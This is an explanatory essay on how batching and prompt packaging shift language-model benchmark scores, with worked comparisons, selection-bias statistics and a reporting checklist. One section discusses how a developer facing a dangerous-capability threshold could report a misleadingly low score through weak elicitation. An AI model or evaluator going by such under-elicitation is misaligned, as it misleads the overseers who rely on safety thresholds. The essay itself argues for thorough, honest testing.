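Suppose one report gives GPT-4o an accuracy of 75.8% on a set of ImageNet photographs, and another gives Qwen3-VL 77.0% on the same photographs. Both reports call the test zero-shot and mention ten photographs per prompt. A reader would probably conclude that the models are about equally good, with Qwen3-VL slightly ahead.

These scores come from the ImageNet experiment by Kisel and colleagues, but the queries were packaged differently for each one. GPT-4o's batches mixed classes at random, while each of Qwen3-VL's held a single class. The table shows GPT-4o's lead in percentage points for each pairing of batch types.

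| | Qwen3-VL, mixed (63.5%) | Qwen3-VL, one class (77.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, mixed (75.8%) | 12.3 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o, one class (86.0%) | 22.6 | 9.1 |

GPT-4o leads by 12.3 or 9.1 points, depending on the package, when both models are given the same one. If the packages differ, it can appear either slightly behind or almost 23 points ahead. All four scores used batches of ten, so checking the batch size would not reveal the difference in packaging.

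If `acc(A, p)` is the accuracy of model A under package p, the difference between any two scores splits into two parts:

`acc(A, p) - acc(B, q) = [acc(A, p) - acc(B, p)] + [acc(B, p) - acc(B, q)]`

The first bracket is the difference between the models under the same package, and the second is the effect of the package on model B. With GPT-4o as model A, the sum is 12.3 − 13.5 = −1.2.

The package effect measured on one model gives only a rough correction for another. One-class batches raised GPT-4o's score by 10.2 points over mixed batches. Subtracting that from Qwen3-VL's 77.0% on one-class batches gives an estimate of about 66.7% on mixed batches, which is 3.2 points too high because one-class batches helped Qwen3-VL more.

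With the corrected labels, GPT-4o still leads in the misleading pairing, but by only 2.6 points, compared with 10.0 points when both models get mixed batches.

### One package for every model

The obvious way to make a comparison fair is to give every model the same prompts. This takes little work, is easy to repeat, and stops developers from tuning the packaging to suit their own model. It also works well for checking whether a new version of a model has got better or worse at something.

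*UNICBench* takes this approach with its one prompt per document, which the paper says speeds up testing "while maintaining fair comparison among different models".

Every model gets the same batches, but the batch size depends on the kind of document. Literary texts have fewer than two questions each on average, code files have five, and official documents have about 15. If a model does worse on official documents than on literary texts, the larger batches could be part of the reason. An evaluator would need single-query scores to find out.

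The same prompt can also be harder for some models than for others. The text prompt in *UNICBench* forbids any written analysis. A reasoning model can still count in its reasoning trace, but other models have to produce the number straight away. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the exact count in 47.3% of its usable answers with reasoning on and in 40.1% with reasoning off.

Even a small formatting choice can change the gap between models. Kisel and colleagues asked for either the name of the class or its number in a list:

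| Model | Class name | Class number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 64.2% | 48.0% |
| InternVL3.5 | 63.7% | 57.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6% | 7.7% |

An evaluator might choose numbers because they are short and easy to parse. That choice would increase GPT-4o's lead over Qwen3-VL from 10 points to 22 and put InternVL3.5 well ahead of Qwen3-VL instead of level with it.

Queries can't always be packaged the same way for every model. InternVL3.5 accepted only one image per request, so it couldn't be included in a test with batches of ten. PaliGemma 2 couldn't fit the names of all 1,000 classes into its prompt.

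One query per prompt is the safest choice for a single fixed package, because every model can handle it and no other query can interfere. But it doesn't predict how models will rank in batches, as the reversals in the REST results show. If the budget allows, running two or three fixed packages and reporting all the results is better. Leading under all of them is much stronger evidence that a model is better.

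### The best package for each model

An evaluator who wants to know what each model can do has good reason to vary the packaging between models. Kisel and colleagues gave LLaVA-OneVision one photograph at a time and GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL ten at a time, because they considered it unfair to test LLaVA-OneVision under conditions known to reduce its performance. Batches of ten would have lowered its score by about 15 points.

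They also compared two ways of asking the question. One prompt listed all 1,000 classes. The other gave no list and let the model name what it saw. In both cases, software matched any answer that wasn't a class name to the nearest one. Their main comparison uses whichever method worked better for each model. These are the scores on all 31,250 photographs, with the original labels:

| Model | With the list | Without the list | Better of the two |
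|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 70.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 66.7% | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.3% | 59.2% | 64.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 52.7% | 62.0% | 62.0% |

InternVL3.5 beats LLaVA-OneVision by almost 12 points with the list but loses by almost three without it. If we use each model's better result, InternVL3.5 leads by about two points. All three comparisons are correct, but the last probably comes closest to comparing what the two models can recognise.

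The weakness of this policy is that a model's score depends on how hard the evaluator searches for a good prompt. A developer who spends a month on prompts for its own model and an afternoon on a rival's will report a gap that partly reflects the difference in effort. Every model should therefore get the same list of packages and the same number of attempts.

The evaluator also has to exclude packages that give away answers. In the opening example, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL both score highest with the one-class batch, which nobody could build without the correct labels.

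### The package people will use

The best way to choose a model for a particular job is to test it on that job, with the same number of items per prompt. When Pipal and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, it lost at least 27 points in batches of 250 tweets, which matters to a company that plans to label that many per prompt but not to one that plans to label 25.

This policy also allows a fair comparison on cost. Each model can run at the largest batch size it handles well, and the buyer can compare the price per correct answer. A model that needs one query per prompt may then cost more per correct answer than a slightly less accurate model that can handle 50.

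Scores measured with one way of packaging queries don't transfer well to others. The same model may answer single questions in a chat window, sort thousands of records and process a batch of photographs. No single score describes all three uses, and the evaluator may not know about any of them when the model is released. People also change their prompts, so a score that matched a product in June may not match it in December.

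Testing only the intended use is also a poor way to look for dangerous abilities, because someone who wants to misuse a model can package their queries in any way that works.

### How choosing a package inflates a score

Suppose an evaluator tries five packages, and the model's true accuracy is 70% under each. Each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of two points, about what a test of 525 queries would give. The scores might be 68%, 69%, 70%, 71% and 73%. If the evaluator reports the highest score, it will be about 2.3 points too high on average.

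The expected excess is

`σ × E_k`

where `σ` is the standard error of each score and `E_k` is the average value of the largest of `k` draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Packages tried | E_k | Average excess when σ is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |

Comparing models by their best scores can easily favor the model that was tested with more ways of packaging the queries. If two models are equally good, and the evaluator tries five ways on the first and one on the second, the first will come out ahead five times in six, because each of the six scores is equally likely to be the highest.

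In practice the excess is usually smaller. If every package uses the same queries, an unusually easy set raises all five scores together and doesn't affect which is highest. When the errors in the scores have a correlation of `r`, the excess shrinks by a factor of `√(1 - r)`. At a correlation of 0.75, five packages produce an excess of about 1.2 points instead of 2.3. The excess also shrinks when one package is much better than the others, because that package will usually score highest regardless of chance.

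Choosing the better of two methods also inflates a score less when the test is larger. Kisel and colleagues made this choice using 31,250 photographs, where the standard error is about a quarter of a point. It could have inflated a score by at most about 0.15 points, far less than the differences in their results.

The remedy is to choose the package using one set of queries and measure its score on another. With 1,000 queries, the evaluator might use 300 to choose and 700 to report. The choice will sometimes be wrong, because 300 queries are too few to distinguish packages with similar accuracy. Even then, the reported score will be an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy with the chosen package, which will be only slightly worse than the best one.

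If 1,000 queries are too few to divide this way, the evaluator can split them in half, choose a package using each half and score it on the other. The average of the two scores uses every query. If different packages score best on the two halves, the average measures how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of package, and the evaluator should report it as such.

Related queries, such as ten photographs from one burst or all the questions about one document, have to stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise the evaluator could choose a package using near-copies of the test queries. The split also works only once, because an evaluator who tries another package after a disappointing final score is again using the test set to choose.

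### When a low score is good news

Most people who choose a package want a high score. But if a company has promised to add safeguards or stop development once a model passes some level of dangerous ability, it benefits from a low score, and a weak package can produce one. By the same calculation as before, reporting the lowest of five equally good packages makes a model look 2.3 points weaker on average.

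Suppose a company's limit is 60% on a test of some hazardous skill, and its model scores 55% on single queries, with a standard error of two points. The usual one-sided 95% upper bound is 58.3%, which is below the limit but accounts only for chance variation. On the wildlife photographs, adding unlabelled photographs from mixed classes raised accuracy by 6.5 points. A gain that large on the hazardous test would raise the model's score to 61.5%, over the limit.

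The company should therefore try several packages, choose the one that scores highest on a separate set of queries, and measure it again on fresh queries. If the new score is 58%, with the same standard error, the upper bound is 61.3% and the company can't claim that the model is below the limit. Even if the score were lower, a package that nobody tried might score higher, so the limit needs a safety margin.

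Some packages that raise the score shouldn't count. A useful test is whether the person of concern could build the same prompt. Someone misusing a model could collect unlabelled examples, ask several questions at once or feed the model its own answers, but they couldn't sort the questions by their correct answers. A package that sorts them this way can push a harmless model over the limit.

*UNICBench* gives a lower-stakes example of how weak elicitation can mislead. To save time and money, it ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning effort and OpenAI's older o3 with low effort. On the text questions, o3 gave the exact count in 61.1% of its usable answers and GPT-5 in only 36.2%. GPT-5 had very little room to count, because it was set to minimal reasoning and was not allowed to write out its analysis. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well it could count with more room to reason.

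### What companies promise to do

A safety framework is a company's written policy for handling catastrophic risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. One criterion is whether a framework justifies its elicitation methods as thorough enough to match what a real attacker could achieve. OpenAI scored 90% on it, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, and five companies scored zero.

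Outside checks were weaker. No company scored above 25% for having third parties vet or contribute to its test procedures. Anthropic scored 50% and OpenAI 25% for letting third parties repeat the tests, and both companies decided for themselves whether to allow it.

These scores are based on what companies wrote down, and a company may test more or less thoroughly than its policy requires. Some of the documents have also changed since the assessment closed. Anthropic, for example, released a new version of its policy in February 2026. The elicitation criterion is also broad, so even a high score doesn't show that a company varies how it packages its questions.

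The effect of packaging on a safety decision also depends on how precise the limit is. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for setting numerical capability thresholds. Many use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. When the limit is that vague, a difference of a few points in a score won't automatically change the decision, but it can change how the decision-makers interpret the results.

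### What academic papers disclose

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, May 2026, revised September 2026) is an audit of academic papers that test language models. A language model extracted the details from 18,574 papers, using only the abstract for most of them and the full text for 4,766.

Among the full texts, 71.9% described the prompting strategy. Of those testing a model capable of reasoning, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on, and 18.4% gave the date of the test. Only 1.18% reported every setting that applied to their model, though that share rose from 0.60% for papers from 2023 to 3.00% for papers from 2026.

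Papers could be even worse at reporting packaging. The audit's list of settings includes temperature, reasoning and tool use, but not batching, so a paper could report everything on the list and still omit how many queries shared a prompt. The audit can't show how often this happens, and the papers with available full text weren't a random sample.

Missing details do more harm when a paper draws broad conclusions. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their findings about AI in general rather than about the models tested. If a weak package lowers one model's score, readers may conclude that AI can't do the task. Gringras and Salahshoor link this to a wider concern about elicitation that the testing organisations Apollo Research, METR and AISI have all raised.

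### A reporting record

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist. They estimate that a typical paper could report the three core items in about two sentences. These items are the exact model version, the kind of capability claim the paper makes and, where it applies, the reasoning mode. One more sentence could describe the basic packaging: "Each prompt held 20 shuffled queries and no other examples, and missing answers (1.2%) count as wrong."

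A fuller record can go in an appendix. This one is for an invented test on wildlife photographs:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Exact version name, tested 20 November 2026 through the developer's own service |
| Reasoning and limits | Reasoning on, medium effort, at most 32,000 tokens per response |
| Queries and answers | 1,000 photographs of nine species, with the dataset's original labels |
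| Layout | All questions first, then all answers |
| Batch size | 20, in 50 prompts per shuffle |
| Composition | Random order, three shuffles, seeds 17, 18 and 19 |
| Extra inputs | None |
| Labels in the prompt | None, whether correct or self-generated |
| Answer format | Photograph number and species name |
| Missing answers | 1.2%, counted as wrong, with no retries |
| How the package was chosen | Best of batch sizes 1, 5, 20 and 50 on 300 other photographs |
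| Score | 71.2%, standard error 1.9 points, allowing for shared prompts |
| Single-query baseline | 68.9% on the same 1,000 photographs |

The single-query baseline is the most useful result for comparing reports, because it gives them at least one packaging in common. It costs more than a batched run, but running it on a random sample of a few hundred queries is much better than having no baseline.

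Publishing the prompts and raw responses would be better still, because other people could then check the order of the queries and recount the missing answers. If a benchmark's questions have to stay secret, the evaluator can still publish whether the answer to each numbered query was right, wrong or missing.

Recounting missing answers can change a ranking. *UNICBench* leaves them out of its accuracy figures and reports them separately. Multiplying the two published figures gives the share of all questions that each model answered exactly:

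| Model | Usable answers | Exact, out of usable answers | Exact, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.8% | 53.3% | 37% |
| Phi-4 | 69.7% | 41.9% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 97.1% | 39.8% | 39% |

GPT-4o moves from last to first. Neither column measures only counting ability. Some of the missing answers may come from documents too long for the smaller models, and one failed request leaves every question about its document unanswered. Still, the first accuracy column is not comparable with scores from a report that counts missing answers as wrong.

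### Deciding whether two scores are comparable

A reader with two scores from different reports can work through these steps:

1. Check that both reports used the same queries, correct answers and scoring rule. If they didn't, rescore one of them or stop.
2. Treat missing answers the same way in both scores.
3. Check whether either package used the correct labels, or gave the model information that the intended user wouldn't have. If so, use that model's single-query baseline instead.
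4. If the packages match, compare the scores and name the package in the conclusion.
5. If they don't match, compare the two single-query baselines.
6. If a baseline is missing, find out how much the difference in packaging has changed scores for similar models and tasks. Treat the ranking as unknown if an effect of that size could reverse it.
7. If the leading score is the best of several packages on the test set itself, reduce it by `σ × E_k`. Then check whether the remaining lead is larger than chance would explain.

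In step 6, an effect matters only if it runs in the direction that could reverse the ranking. Suppose model A scores 78% on single queries and model B scores 71% in batches of 50, with no single-query baseline for B. If batching raised B's score, A's lead on single queries is more than seven points and the ranking stands. But if batching lowered B's score by ten points, B would score 81% on single queries and beat A. LLaVA-OneVision lost 15 points in batches of ten, so the reader can't rule out such a drop without knowing more about B.

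If the packages have similar standard errors, the reduction in step 7 is the most that selection could have added on average. If the higher score still leads after this reduction, the lead is unlikely to come from selection alone. The lower score doesn't need correcting, since that would only widen the gap.

The comparison at the start fails at step 3 if the second report describes sorting its photographs by class. If the report doesn't describe the order, the reader reaches step 6. Sorting by class changed these two models' scores by 10 and 13 points, so a lead of 1.2 points doesn't show which model is better.

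When the decision matters and the reports aren't enough to make it, the reader can ask both models the same 300 queries, one per prompt. If exactly one model is right on a quarter of the queries, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 2.9 points. That is precise enough to confirm a lead like GPT-4o's 12 points on mixed batches, but not a lead of three points.
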